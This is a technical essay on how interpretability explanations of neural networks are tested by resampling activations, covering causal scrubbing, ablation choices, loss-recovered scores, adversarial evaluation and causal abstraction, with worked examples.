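# Testing interpretability explanations by sampling from them

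## What it means to test an explanation by sampling from it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers examine a network's inputs, internal values, and outputs to develop an explanation, which is a claim about which properties of the inputs and internal states matter for a given behavior and how those properties combine. One way to test an explanation is to generate new inputs or internal states that keep only the properties that supposedly matter, run the network with them, and check whether it behaves as before.

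The field needs tests because an explanation can be partly right and still omit most of what produces a model's behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists incompleteness as the first limitation. An analyst may find one real causal pathway, such as a block that retrieves facts about Paris, and miss others that contribute to the same answer. Researchers had mostly handled such doubts case by case. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 write-up from the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that this required deep familiarity with both the explanation and the phenomenon, as well as considerable personal judgment. It proposed deriving the test mechanically from the explanation.

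### Inside the network

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps, grouped into layers. As the network processes an input, each of its components produces a list of numbers called an activation. Most current language models are transformers, which take in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every token that might come next. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP block, which works on each position separately.

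Every one of these components reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its own output back to it. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream after layer L is

r(L) = r(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + [a(2) + m(2)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)],

where r(0) is the initial translation of the tokens into numbers, and a(k) and m(k) are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer k add. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can take out one component's contribution and put in another while the other terms at that point stay as they were. Most of the tests that follow depend on this.

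A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher thinks carries out a behavior. The usual example is the induction circuit, two attention heads that work together to continue repeated text. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, they raise the probability of B.

Whole components are often too coarse a unit of analysis. Single neurons (the individual numbers in an activation) are awkward too, because one neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers commonly conjecture that networks store more features than they have dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network meant to separate these directions. It rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is an SAE feature, and in good cases it corresponds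 to something a person can name.

Loss is the quantity that training reduces. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Many explanations concern average loss on a stated set of inputs, and the behavior they explain is that average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats a mechanistic explanation as always relative to a behavior and a distribution of examples. An explanation that holds for arithmetic problems may fail on news articles, so a tester has to state the test distribution, which is the population from which the test draws its inputs and replacements.

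### From a claim to interchangeable samples

Suppose a network reads a whole number and answers whether it is even, and a researcher claims that one component detects even numbers. If this explanation is complete, nothing else about the number in the component's activation affects the network's answer, so replacing the activation on 4 with the activation on 8 should leave the answer unchanged. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 8 and records the component's activation, then runs it on 4, substitutes the recorded activation, lets the remaining layers finish, and checks whether the answer is the same as before.

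A claim about what matters to a network's behavior also implies what can vary without changing that behavior, so it defines a set of samples that the network should treat as equivalent. Redwood Research built its method on this idea, treating an interpretability hypothesis as a list of the activations that one can resample without affecting behavior.

One successful swap is weak evidence that a component detects even numbers. It might detect only multiples of four, while another part of the network handles 6 and 10. Replacing 4 with 8 would still work, but replacing it with 6 might expose the mistake. This is why testers draw many replacements at random from all the even numbers in the test distribution. But if the only even numbers in the distribution were 4, 8 and 12, "even" and "multiple of four" would pick out the same numbers, and no number of swaps could distinguish the two explanations.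 Redwood Research lists this among the method's limits.

In probing, an older method, researchers train a small classifier to read a property off an activation. A successful probe shows that evenness is present in the activation but not whether any later layer uses it, which a swap can help determine.

### The test written out

We can split the network at some point into an upstream part h and a downstream part g, so that its output on an input x is g(h(x)). If the explanation is about a single component, h(x) contains that component's activation and everything else g needs, and the test changes only that activation.

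The explanation gives a distribution Q(· | x) over replacements for h(x). In the running example, with x = 4, sampling from Q means picking an even number from the test distribution and taking the component's activation on that number. The tester draws an input x, draws a replacement z from Q(· | x), and compares g(z) with g(h(x)). The tester repeats this for as many pairs as is practical.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a close relative of this set-up. The score there is an average over two declared distributions, D for the inputs and Π for the interventions, meaning the changes that the tester makes inside the network:

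θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π,

where Y is a score between 0 and 1. If Y measures disagreement, then fidelity is 1 − θ. Asiaee draws X and I independently, whereas Q here depends on x, because an even number has to get its replacement from another even number. In one of the paper's examples the tester swaps each of several internal variables with probability p. At p = 0.1 the resulting score concerns mild disturbances and at p = 0.5 much more severe ones, and these are different claims about the same explanation. A fidelity of 95 percent therefore means little to someone who does not know which Q produced it.

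If Q always returns h(x) itself, the test passes automatically. This Q corresponds to the explanation that everything in the activation matters, which is safe but uninformative. If Q instead ignores x and returns the activation on an arbitrary input, the explanation is that nothing in the activation matters for the behavior. That is a bold claim, so a pass would be informative. Between these extremes, a pass is more informative the more variation the explanation permits.

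The test doesn't penalize an explanation for including properties that the later layers don't use. Suppose the researcher claims that the component tracks both evenness and the number's last digit, but the later layers don't use the digit. Q then returns activations from a narrower set of numbers, those with the same last digit, and the explanation passes as easily as before. To detect the unused property, a tester needs swaps that should change the output if the explanation is right. An interchange intervention does this by putting the activation from an input that differs in the property being tested into the run on 4 and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

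### Where the samples come from

Researchers have used four sources for the replacements.

- Activations from other inputs: record what the component produced on a different input and insert that.
- Activations composed from features: add up SAE features in a combination that the explanation permits.
- Activations rebuilt from text: have one language model describe an activation in words and another turn the words back into numbers.
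- Newly generated inputs: write fresh inputs that fit the explanation and run the network on them from the start.

For newly generated inputs, the cut sits at the very beginning: h does nothing, and g is the entire network.

Activations borrowed from other inputs are ones the network actually produced, but there may be too few of them. Redwood Research gives the example of an explanation that depends on one person's first and last names each appearing at three exact positions in a text. Probably only one text in a large web corpus fits, so there is no other text to swap in. The other three sources can supply unlimited samples, but some may be unlike anything the network processes in ordinary use.

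### The downstream network as measuring instrument

The tester judges z only by g(z), so if g(z) equals g(h(x)), the test cannot detect any difference between z and h(x), however large. This is often desirable, because an explanation of a behavior need not account for information that the behavior does not depend on.

It can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that networks often have redundant pathways. A feature may contribute to the unaltered network's output but look unimportant when judged by g, because another pathway delivers the same information once a researcher removes the feature.

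The survey also describes a failure in the opposite direction, from Makelov and colleagues (2024), in which a wrong explanation looks right. An activation may have one part that tracks the concept of interest but that no later layer reads, and a second part that hardly varies on ordinary inputs but would strongly affect later layers if it did. If a researcher swaps activations along a direction that mixes the two, the second part changes by an amount that depends on the concept. The answer then changes as the explanation predicts, but through a route that the network was not using before the swap.

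The test can also miss small errors in z. The activations that a network produces on ordinary inputs tend to sit on plateaus, regions where a slight push leaves the output nearly unchanged, so a sample that is slightly wrong but still on the plateau will pass. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that these plateaus are flatter around real activations than around artificial ones in the smallest GPT-2 language model.

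Despite these faults, g has one major advantage as an instrument: the explanation did not shape it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats explaining and verifying as separate processes and examines whether each method's check stays independent of the explanation. Independence is hard to maintain with replacement models, more readable networks that researchers train to imitate the original. An explanation drawn from the imitation primarily describes the imitation, and applies to the original only if the imitation is faithful. Running the samples through the original g avoids that particular circularity.

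### Three standards of agreement

"Behaves as before" can mean several things. With nothing replaced, the even-number network gives the answer "even" a probability of 0.9 for the inputs 4 and 8, and 0.1 for 3 and 7. The table compares these outputs with those from three kinds of replacement. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Source of the activation | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 | Average | Mean KL divergence |
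|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Numbers of the same parity | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A blend of even and odd | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Numbers of the opposite parity | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.76 |

The standard of equal averages requires only that E[g(z)] = E[g(h(x))]. Everything here meets it, including the replacements that reverse every answer.

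A stricter requirement is that the output distribution stay the same, so that each value appears as often across the whole test set as it did before. The blend fails because it always outputs 0.5, whereas the network outputs 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. The opposite-parity replacements still meet this requirement because they produce the same values in the same proportions, but for the wrong inputs.

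Only agreement input by input rules them out. Here g(z) has to match g(h(x)) for every x and every z that Q can return.

The last column measures how badly each row misses that target. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For an original distribution p and an altered one r over possible outputs t,

KL(p ‖ r) = Σ p(t) · log [ p(t) / r(t) ].

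KL divergence is zero when p and r are identical and grows without limit as r's probability for an outcome that p makes likely approaches zero. For the blend on input 4, with natural logarithms, it is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With language models, researchers usually compute it for each input, between the next-token probabilities before and after the replacement, and then average the results. Applying the formula to the pooled outputs would test the weaker, distributional standard. Giglemiani and colleagues instead measured straight-line distance between final-layer activations, because plots of KL divergence tended to obscure the plateaus.

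Many explanations address average loss, which reveals the reversed answers on some tasks but not on others. If the task is to say whether a number is even, the network's average loss is 0.11, and the opposite-parity replacements raise it to 2.30. If "yes" is instead correct for numbers above five, the same network outputs are right about 8 and 3 and wrong about 4 and 7, for an average loss of 1.20. With the opposite-parity replacements, the network is right about 4 and 7 and wrong about 8 and 3, but the average is still 1.20 because gains on some inputs cancel losses on others. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, which tried Redwood's method on small programs with known workings, found that such cancellation is more likely when the model does its task poorly, and advised looking at the loss on individual samples.

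Disagreements can also cancel out within a single input if a tester averages g(z) over many draws of z before comparing the result with g(h(x)). Asiaee avoids this in the fidelity score by measuring the disagreement for each pair of input and intervention before averaging.

In the discussion under *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, one reader argued for comparing output distributions directly, because reducing behavior to a single number makes any comparison hard. A reply defended using averages, since sometimes the goal is to explain an average, such as why a model does well on a validation set (examples held back from training), perhaps to predict whether it will do well elsewhere. The reply added that networks also contain interference that amounts to random noise. An explanation that leaves this noise out will score badly on KL divergence, even though understanding the noise wouldn't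 help with the prediction.

That seems right for claims about average performance. It doesn't apply to claims about what the network will do with a particular input, because a network with every answer reversed can have the same average as the original.

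## How causal scrubbing turns an explanation into resampled activations

The even-number explanation concerned one component, so one kind of swap could test it. Most explanations cover several components and describe how their outputs combine. A researcher could test each claim with its own swap, but would have to choose the swaps and could miss errors that do little damage separately but may do more together. In causal scrubbing, a program works out which replacements the explanation permits at each point in the network and makes them all in the same run.

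Causal scrubbing grew out of ablation, in which a researcher replaces a component's activation and checks whether performance suffers. Causal scrubbing tests claims about which components matter and claims about what information each one processes. Ablations suit the first kind of claim but generally not the second, as Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues observed in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an early draft of the method's write-up.

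### Writing the explanation as two graphs

The method needs the explanation in a form that a program can read. Redwood Research uses computational graphs, diagrams in which each node is a calculation and each arrow carries one node's result into another. A hypothesis is a triple (G, I, c):

- G is the graph of the network, including the steps that turn its output into the measured quantity, such as the loss.
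- I is the interpretation graph, a simpler calculation that the network supposedly carries out.
- c is a map that pairs each node of I with its own node in G. Wherever I has an arrow between two nodes, G must have one between their partners.

The behavior is the average of f(x) over a dataset D, written E[f(x)]. Each x contains both the input and its correct label. G has to compute f exactly.

The map c only pairs nodes of I with nodes of G. It gives no rule for turning a value in I, such as "True", into an activation. The test therefore requires only that any two inputs with the same value at a node of I be interchangeable at the partner node in G, and it doesn't examine how a component encodes a property. Nodes of G without a partner are irrelevant according to the explanation.

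Researchers may redraw G as long as it still computes f, and much of the method's flexibility comes from this. Suppose the claim is that only one direction within an activation carries the relevant information. The researcher can split the activation into its part along that direction and the remainder, and leave the remainder without a partner. A claim about a quantity works similarly. If φ(x) is the predicted activation and a(x) the real one, the researcher writes

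a(x) = φ(x) + [a(x) − φ(x)]

and treats the bracket as irrelevant. If the prediction is poor, the bracket contains something the network needs, and resampling it will do damage.

### A run worked by hand

In Redwood's example, the input is three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, with a True or False label. Components A, B and C each read all three numbers. D reads their outputs and produces the answer, which f compares with the label. According to the explanation, A checks whether z₁ is greater than 3, B checks whether z₂ is greater than 3, C is irrelevant, and D answers True if either check succeeds.

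The explanation permits two kinds of replacement. The first exchanges activations that are equivalent according to I. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both labeled True. Both start with a number above 3, so A's activations on the two inputs can be exchanged. B's activations can't, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. D's can, because at least one check succeeds on each input. The second kind replaces anything the explanation treats as irrelevant with its value on any input. This applies to C, the z₂ and z₃ that reach A, and the z₁ and z₃ that reach B.

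The algorithm starts at the output and works backward. Each node it reaches has a reference input. For every relevant node feeding into that one, the algorithm picks a random input from the dataset that gives the feeding node the same value in I as the reference input does. This becomes the feeding node's reference input, and the procedure repeats there. For the irrelevant nodes, the algorithm draws one input from the whole dataset and uses their activations on that input.

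Here is one run with (5, 6, 7) as the starting reference. The inputs other than Redwood's two are invented.

1. The output needs D and the label. The label has to stay True. D needs an input on which at least one check succeeds, and the draw gives (8, 0, 4).
2. D needs A, B and C, and the reference is now (8, 0, 4), on which A's check succeeds and B's fails. The draw for A gives (9, 1, 2) and the draw for B gives (7, 3, 5). C can use anything and gets (1, 2, 9).
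3. A must keep the 9. Its other two numbers come from a random input, (2, 8, 0), so A runs on (9, 8, 0).
4. B must keep the 3. Its other numbers come from (4, 8, 1), so B runs on (4, 3, 1).

| Component | Numbers it receives | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 8, 0 | True |
| B | 4, 3, 1 | False |
| C | 1, 2, 9 | Makes no difference |
| D | Outputs of A, B and C | True |

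If the explanation is right, the network still answers True even though all three original numbers have been replaced. B's result has changed from True to False, which the explanation allows because D's answer depends only on whether at least one check succeeded.

Now suppose that A detects numbers from 4 to 8. Just giving D its activation on (8, 0, 4) would not reveal the mistake, because 8 is in that range. In the full run, A receives a 9 and returns False. None of D's inputs then makes it answer True, so the loss goes up.

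Repeating the procedure from many starting references and averaging f gives the scrubbed expectation, E_scrubbed. If the explanation is accurate, this should be close to the original E[f(x)].

### Loss recovered

When f is a loss, Redwood reports the result as a percentage. The formula, from Redwood Research's appendix, is

loss recovered = (E_scrubbed − E_random) / (E_model − E_random) × 100%.

E_model is the original network's average loss. E_random is its average loss after the researcher shuffles the labels, so that each output is compared with the label of a random example. If the explanation is that the outputs are unrelated to the inputs, the score is 0 percent.

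The even-number network from earlier had an average loss of 0.11. With shuffled labels, it would be right half the time by luck, and its average loss would be 1.20. An explanation with a scrubbed loss of 0.33 would therefore recover about 80 percent. The blend that always produced a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so it recovers about 46 percent, even though it contains no information about whether a number is even. A confident network with shuffled labels does worse than one that always answers 0.5, so an explanation that accounts for nothing can still score well above zero against this baseline. Redwood chose the baseline anyway because it wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it makes.

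The score is negative whenever scrubbing raises the loss more than shuffling the labels does. Replacing every activation with one of the opposite parity gives a loss of 2.30 and a score of −100 percent.

Scores exceed 100 percent when the scrubbed network outperforms the original. Suppose a network predicts a quantity by adding two terms, and both contain the same random error, with variance 1. The errors add up, so the mean squared error is 4. If the explanation omits the connection between the errors, scrubbing takes them from different inputs, they partly cancel, and the mean squared error drops to 2. With a shuffled-label loss of 20, loss recovered is (2 − 20)/(4 − 20), or 112.5 percent. Redwood warned that such a gain can offset a loss elsewhere, so an explanation that omits something important may still score near 100 percent.

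A middling score is hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, commented on the write-up a few months later that it had been a substantial mistake to think the team knew how to interpret one. An explanation that scores 50 percent could be basically wrong, or it could be mostly right but missing various minor factors.

### What the random draws keep and what they destroy

Redwood proved that the draws are as random as the explanation allows. The proof uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random draw is, and treats the network as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Scrubbing amounts to running this tree with different inputs on different paths.

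The proof begins with the lemma that, under scrubbing, the values entering each node of I occur together in the same proportions as on ordinary data. For example, if both checks succeed on 30 percent of the dataset, D receives two successes in 30 percent of scrubbed runs. The theorem is that scrubbing assigns inputs to the copies in the highest-entropy way that satisfies this condition. Scrubbing therefore keeps the relationships that the explanation specifies and breaks all others as thoroughly as this condition allows.

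The argument moves through the tree one node at a time, starting from the output. Let U be the values entering a node of I, V the value leaving it, and W the values elsewhere in the tree that the argument has reached. Because V depends only on U,

H(U, W) = H(V, W) + H(U) − H(V) − M(U; W | V),

where H is entropy and M measures how much U and W still reveal about each other once V is known. The lemma fixes H(U) and H(V). The previous step has already made H(V, W) as large as possible. Scrubbing draws U by looking only at V, so M is zero, its lowest possible value, and H(U, W) is at its maximum too. If the set of possible inputs is finite, only one distribution reaches this maximum.

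A related result gives the amount of randomness that scrubbing adds at each node. Suppose the checks in A and B are like two independent coin flips. Together they contain 2 bits of information, but "at least one succeeded" contains only 0.81. According to the explanation, D discards the other 1.19 bits, so scrubbing replaces them with fresh randomness. More specific explanations treat more information as discarded, so scrubbing randomizes more. Redwood considered encouraging specific explanations by limiting how much each one may reduce the entropy, but had not worked this out.

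### Irrelevant parts, together or apart

An explanation may not specify how to vary its irrelevant parts. Suppose two irrelevant nodes feed one important node and two more feed another. The researcher could take all four activations from the same random input, use a separate random input for each pair, or use a separate one for each node. Redwood regards all three as reasonable experiments that test slightly different hypotheses. Sampling the activations more independently allows more swaps, which makes the hypothesis more specific.

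The algorithm uses one random input for each important node and shares it among that node's irrelevant inputs, which is why A's 8 and 0 both came from (2, 8, 0) in the run above. Sampling every irrelevant node separately would make the result depend on how the researcher drew G, since the same calculation can appear as one node or several. It would also produce less natural combinations. The choice can change the score considerably. In the example of the two matching errors, taking both from the same input would have left the mean squared error at 4.

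### The cost of following every path

The algorithm visits each important node once for every path from that node to the output. In the comments on Redwood Research's post, a reader asked whether this would be slow for densely connected interpretations, and Redwood confirmed that the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the interpretation's size.

In a network with a residual stream, information can pass through each block or skip it, so the number of paths doubles with every block. The smallest GPT-2 has 24 blocks in sequence, which gives 2²⁴ paths, or nearly 17 million. An explanation that treats most of the network as irrelevant avoids this growth, because the algorithm computes an irrelevant node's activation directly and doesn't trace it back. The detailed, wide-ranging explanations that researchers would most like to test therefore require the most computation.

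### Why resample instead of deleting

Researchers were testing claims that a component is irrelevant long before causal scrubbing, usually in simpler ways. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another randomly chosen input.

Redwood argues for resampling on the grounds that people who call an activation irrelevant usually mean that it contains no information relevant to the task. The network may still rely on the activation's values having their usual size and spread. Replacing them with enormous numbers would wreck almost any network, so that test would suit only the stronger claim that nothing uses the activation. Resampling keeps the usual range of values and removes only their connection to the current input.

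Zero and mean ablation also change the range of activations. Ordinary inputs may never produce an activation of zero or one equal to the average, so training may not have shaped how later layers respond to these values. Redwood imagines a network that predicts a quantity and gives larger answers when an irrelevant module is set to its mean. Mean ablation would then make the module look useful on examples where the network already guesses too high, and harmful on examples where it guesses too low.

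Redwood's other example involves dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. The network has three modules. Normally it uses M1 and M2, but when dropout removes M2 it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. Suppose M2's average activation is zero. Zero and mean ablation then both set M2 to zero, just as dropout does, so M3 takes over, performance barely changes, and M2 appears irrelevant. Resampling gives M2 an ordinary activation from the wrong input, so the network doesn't switch to M3. Performance falls, which shows that the network was using M2.

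Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, criticize resampling for this behavior. They distinguish deletion, which removes information about the current input, from spoofing, which inserts false information. Resampling an activation does both, so later layers may compute as if the model had received a different input, or the new activation may conflict with the network's other activations and produce an incoherent combination that never occurred in training.

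Li and Janson's alternative sets the component to whichever constant gives the lowest average loss. No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss. If g(a) is the average loss with the component fixed at a, resampling gives an average of g(a) over many values of a, which can't be lower than the minimum of g. They tested this on a standard task for GPT-2 small, completing "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the best constant raised the loss by only 17.7 percent as much as resampling did. They attribute the rest of resampling's effect to spoofing.

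The disagreement comes from two different questions. Li and Janson ask how well the network could have done without a component. In the dropout example, it could have done almost as well, and replacing the component with a good constant would show that. Causal scrubbing tests whether the network, as it stands, uses information that the explanation left out. If false information from M2 makes the later layers' output worse, those layers were using M2, and an explanation that treats it as irrelevant is wrong. I therefore expect resampling to be the better test of an explanation, and the best constant to be the better measure of a component's importance. Resampling isn't entirely natural either, because it may combine real activations in a way that the network never would.

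*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models with mostly zero weights, defends mean ablation. It argues that unnatural activations matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant parts, and that they should then hurt performance much more often than help it. Mean ablation would thus tend to make circuits look worse than they are. To guard against missed variation, the study also checks that performance collapses when the researchers ablate the parts they call relevant. It says this check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and the dropout network shows why. Suppose someone wrongly proposes a circuit of M1 and M3. The circuit passes the first check because it works with M2 fixed at its mean. It also passes the second if M1 is indispensable, because the network then fails when M1 and M3 are ablated.

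Convenience probably matters too, since the same study found in early results that resampling the irrelevant parts, which is only one of causal scrubbing's two requirements, was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Researchers still use different methods. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model, but still uses zero ablation in its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation as a check.

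### One aggressive prediction, and an adversary

In the discussion under *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, Shlegeris proposed describing the method more modestly, as computing one particularly aggressive prediction of a hypothesis, namely that making all these swaps at once won't change the average output. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis has a problem, but it may still be false if the prediction succeeds, because false hypotheses can make true predictions. Shlegeris regretted that the original write-up had presented the method as a test of hypotheses.

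Redwood Research had already constructed an example of how badly this can go. A program receives a number and must guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled code that the program cannot compute. Half the rounds are easy and half are hard. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always earns 0. The program's best policy is to guess in easy rounds, where it averages 0.5 points, and decline in hard ones, which gives an average of 0.25 over all rounds.

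A false explanation is that the program guesses in easy rounds and knows the correct answer in hard ones. For a hard round whose correct answer is 1, scrubbing may then substitute any input for which this explanation implies an answer of 1. Half of these are other hard rounds, where the program declines. The other half are easy rounds in which it guesses 1, which is correct for the original round and earns 10 points. After scrubbing, hard rounds average 5 points, and easy rounds drop to 0.25 because half of their replacements make the program decline. The overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6 because, under the false explanation, the correct answers to hard rounds determine which replacements are allowed.

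As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the addition permit it. Here the adversary would add that the difficulty of the round matters. Hard rounds could then exchange activations only with other hard rounds, and the average would return to 0.25. Such a large change from one added detail shows that the original explanation left out something important. An explanation would pass only if no addition changed its score much.

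Shlegeris later reached seemingly the same idea from another direction. If a hypothesis is true, every set of swaps it permits should leave the output unchanged, so a tester could look for the set that makes the hypothesis look worst instead of using the most random one. Someone replied that an even harsher test would replace all equivalent inputs with the single most damaging one. This differs from adding details to the hypothesis. Redwood also left a serious problem unsolved. An adversary may need to redraw the network as a graph that doesn't fit the original hypothesis, and there was no general way to combine the two.

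Later work tried simpler adversaries. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) paired 1,000 inputs with 1,000 replacements and searched the million combinations for those where the circuit's output differed most from the full model's. For a published circuit for the Mary-and-John task, the KL divergence between circuit and full model averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64. The worst cases often involved romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit become active in those contexts. Researchers could not have seen this pattern from the average alone, and they can use the list of worst cases to decide what to investigate.

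*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) uses a stronger adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues split a small language model's weights into simple pieces and estimate which ones matter for each token. An optimizer then scales down the supposedly unimportant pieces in whatever combination most changes the output. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 optimization steps, 3.84 after 80, and 40.22 after 320. An adversarial score therefore means little unless the tester also reports how much optimization the adversary used. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable. An optimizer with that much freedom can find combinations far from anything in the model's ordinary operation, which an explanation of ordinary behavior need not cover.

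### When the dataset has no suitable swap

Even the strongest adversary in causal scrubbing can only use replacements from dataset inputs that match the reference input exactly on the relevant value. Half the dataset may qualify if that value is a true-or-false property, but if it is a quantity measured to several decimal places, perhaps only the reference input itself will.

If no other input in the dataset matches the reference input on the features the explanation specifies at a node, the algorithm draws the reference input again and changes nothing. The explanation then passes automatically at that node, and readers can't tell this from the final score. Very detailed explanations can therefore score well simply because few or no other inputs match.

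Redwood Research experimented with a generalized version in which a hypothesis gives some swaps more weight than others, so that nearly equal quantities could be swapped. This version still had conceptual problems, including how to combine two hypotheses. Collecting more data would help little with finding matching samples for explanations as specific as the earlier one about names at exact positions. Redwood noted that this difficulty goes away if a researcher can produce matching samples without searching through existing ones.

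## Theory: how many different explanations pass the same test

A wrong explanation can pass causal scrubbing when the dataset has too few matching inputs to reveal the error. More data would not always help, since two contradictory explanations may both predict every result of a test. For example, quicksort and mergesort produce the same sorted list by different steps. How many explanations pass the test depends on what it compares and how freely a researcher can choose which activations represent which steps.

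Much of this theory comes from causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm is a faithful summary of a more complicated system. Researchers have applied it to weather, brains, epidemics and neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a common language for interpretability methods, including causal scrubbing.

### Predicting the effect of a swap

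Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* introduces the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get S₁, keeps the third separately as w, and then adds S₁ and w. The researcher suspects that a component called L₃ holds S₁. An interchange intervention tests this by making the same swap in the algorithm and in the network:

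1. Run the algorithm on a base input, (1, 3, 5). S₁ is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6). S₁ is now 9.
3. Return to the base input and replace its S₁ with the 9 from the source. The output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Record L₃'s activation on (4, 5, 6), insert it into the network's run on (1, 3, 5), and see whether the network outputs 14.

If L₃ held only the first number, the network would output 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. If the later layers ignored L₃, the output would still be 9.

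Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the algorithm and the network agree. For n possible inputs,

IIA = (1/n²) · Σ 1[A(b, s) = N(b, s)],

where the sum covers every pair of a base b and a source s, A(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the swap, and N(b, s) is the network's. The term 1[…] is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. When there are too many pairs to try, researchers estimate the score from a random sample. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score badly, because it may reach its answers in some other way.

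Causal abstraction in the full sense requires more. Let τ translate the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Then for every intervention i on the network, and every input,

F_algorithm(τ(i)) = τ(F_network(i)),

where F gives the values of all the variables after the intervention. Changing the network and translating the result has to give the same values as translating the change and making it in the algorithm. This must hold for S₁ and w as well as for the final sum. IIA compares only the final outputs, so even a score of 100 percent does not establish that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

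### Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing also swaps activations, but only in ways that leave every value in the explanation unchanged. In the adding network, it could give L₃ its activation on (2, 2, 8), whose first two numbers also add up to 4, and the output should stay at 9. The output would also stay at 9 if the later layers ignored L₃, so this swap can't be used to tell whether they do, as with the unused last digit in the even-number example. An interchange intervention would catch that mistake because the output wouldn't change to the predicted 14, but scrubbing can catch it only by also resampling whichever component really holds the sum.

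Scrubbing is more demanding in other ways. It gives each path through the network its own copy of the input, so it can combine more inputs in one run. Suppose B reads the input, C reads B and the input, and D reads B and C. Scrubbing can use a different input on each of the three paths from the input to D, while simple swaps at B and C can bring only two inputs together at D. The 2023 preprint of Geiger's *Causal Abstraction* describes scrubbing as a recursive series of interchange interventions on every connection in the network, including those inside the proposed circuit.

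Changing several activations at once can expose errors that single swaps miss. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) gives the example of a network with five copies of the same component. Each copy checks whether a number is between 5 and 10, and the network answers by majority vote. A false explanation is that two copies check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and one checks both, and that the network answers True if at least four checks succeed.

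Swapping a single activation can't expose the mistake, because one changed vote can't overturn the real network's majority, and the false explanation also predicts that the answer will stay the same. Swapping three at once can expose it. Suppose the base input is 7, both "at least 5" components get their activations on 18, and one "at most 10" component gets its activation on 1. According to the explanation, all three checks still succeed, so the answer should stay True. But 18 and 1 are both outside the real range, so three of the five components vote False, and the network outputs False. The explanation would have passed early versions of the interchange test, which changed one variable at a time. Later versions change several together, as scrubbing does.

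### Checking one step at a time

Jenner had earlier proposed a different test, called locally consistent abstraction. It uses the translation τ explicitly, but checks only the immediate result of each step. For every variable X in the explanation,

f_X(τ(a)) = τ(g_X(a)),

where a is the set of activations that feed into the component paired with X, g_X is what that component does with them, and f_X is the corresponding step of the algorithm. The researcher can translate the activations and then carry out the algorithm's step, or run the component and then translate its result, and the two must match. The explanation passes if any suitable translation exists, except that the final output has to stand for itself. Otherwise a translation that sent every output to the same value would make the test trivial.

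Every causal abstraction is also locally consistent, so the local test is weaker than the full theory. But it is neither consistently stricter nor consistently weaker than IIA and causal scrubbing. Jenner and colleagues found that each of the methods they compared accepts some explanations that another rejects.

| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | IIA | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents steps that never affect the output | Passes | Passes | Fails |
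| Describes one of two identical mechanisms whose results the network averages | Fails | Fails | Often passes |
| Stores the whole input at every step and simplifies nothing | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Makes errors that cancel on average | Can pass | Fails | Fails |

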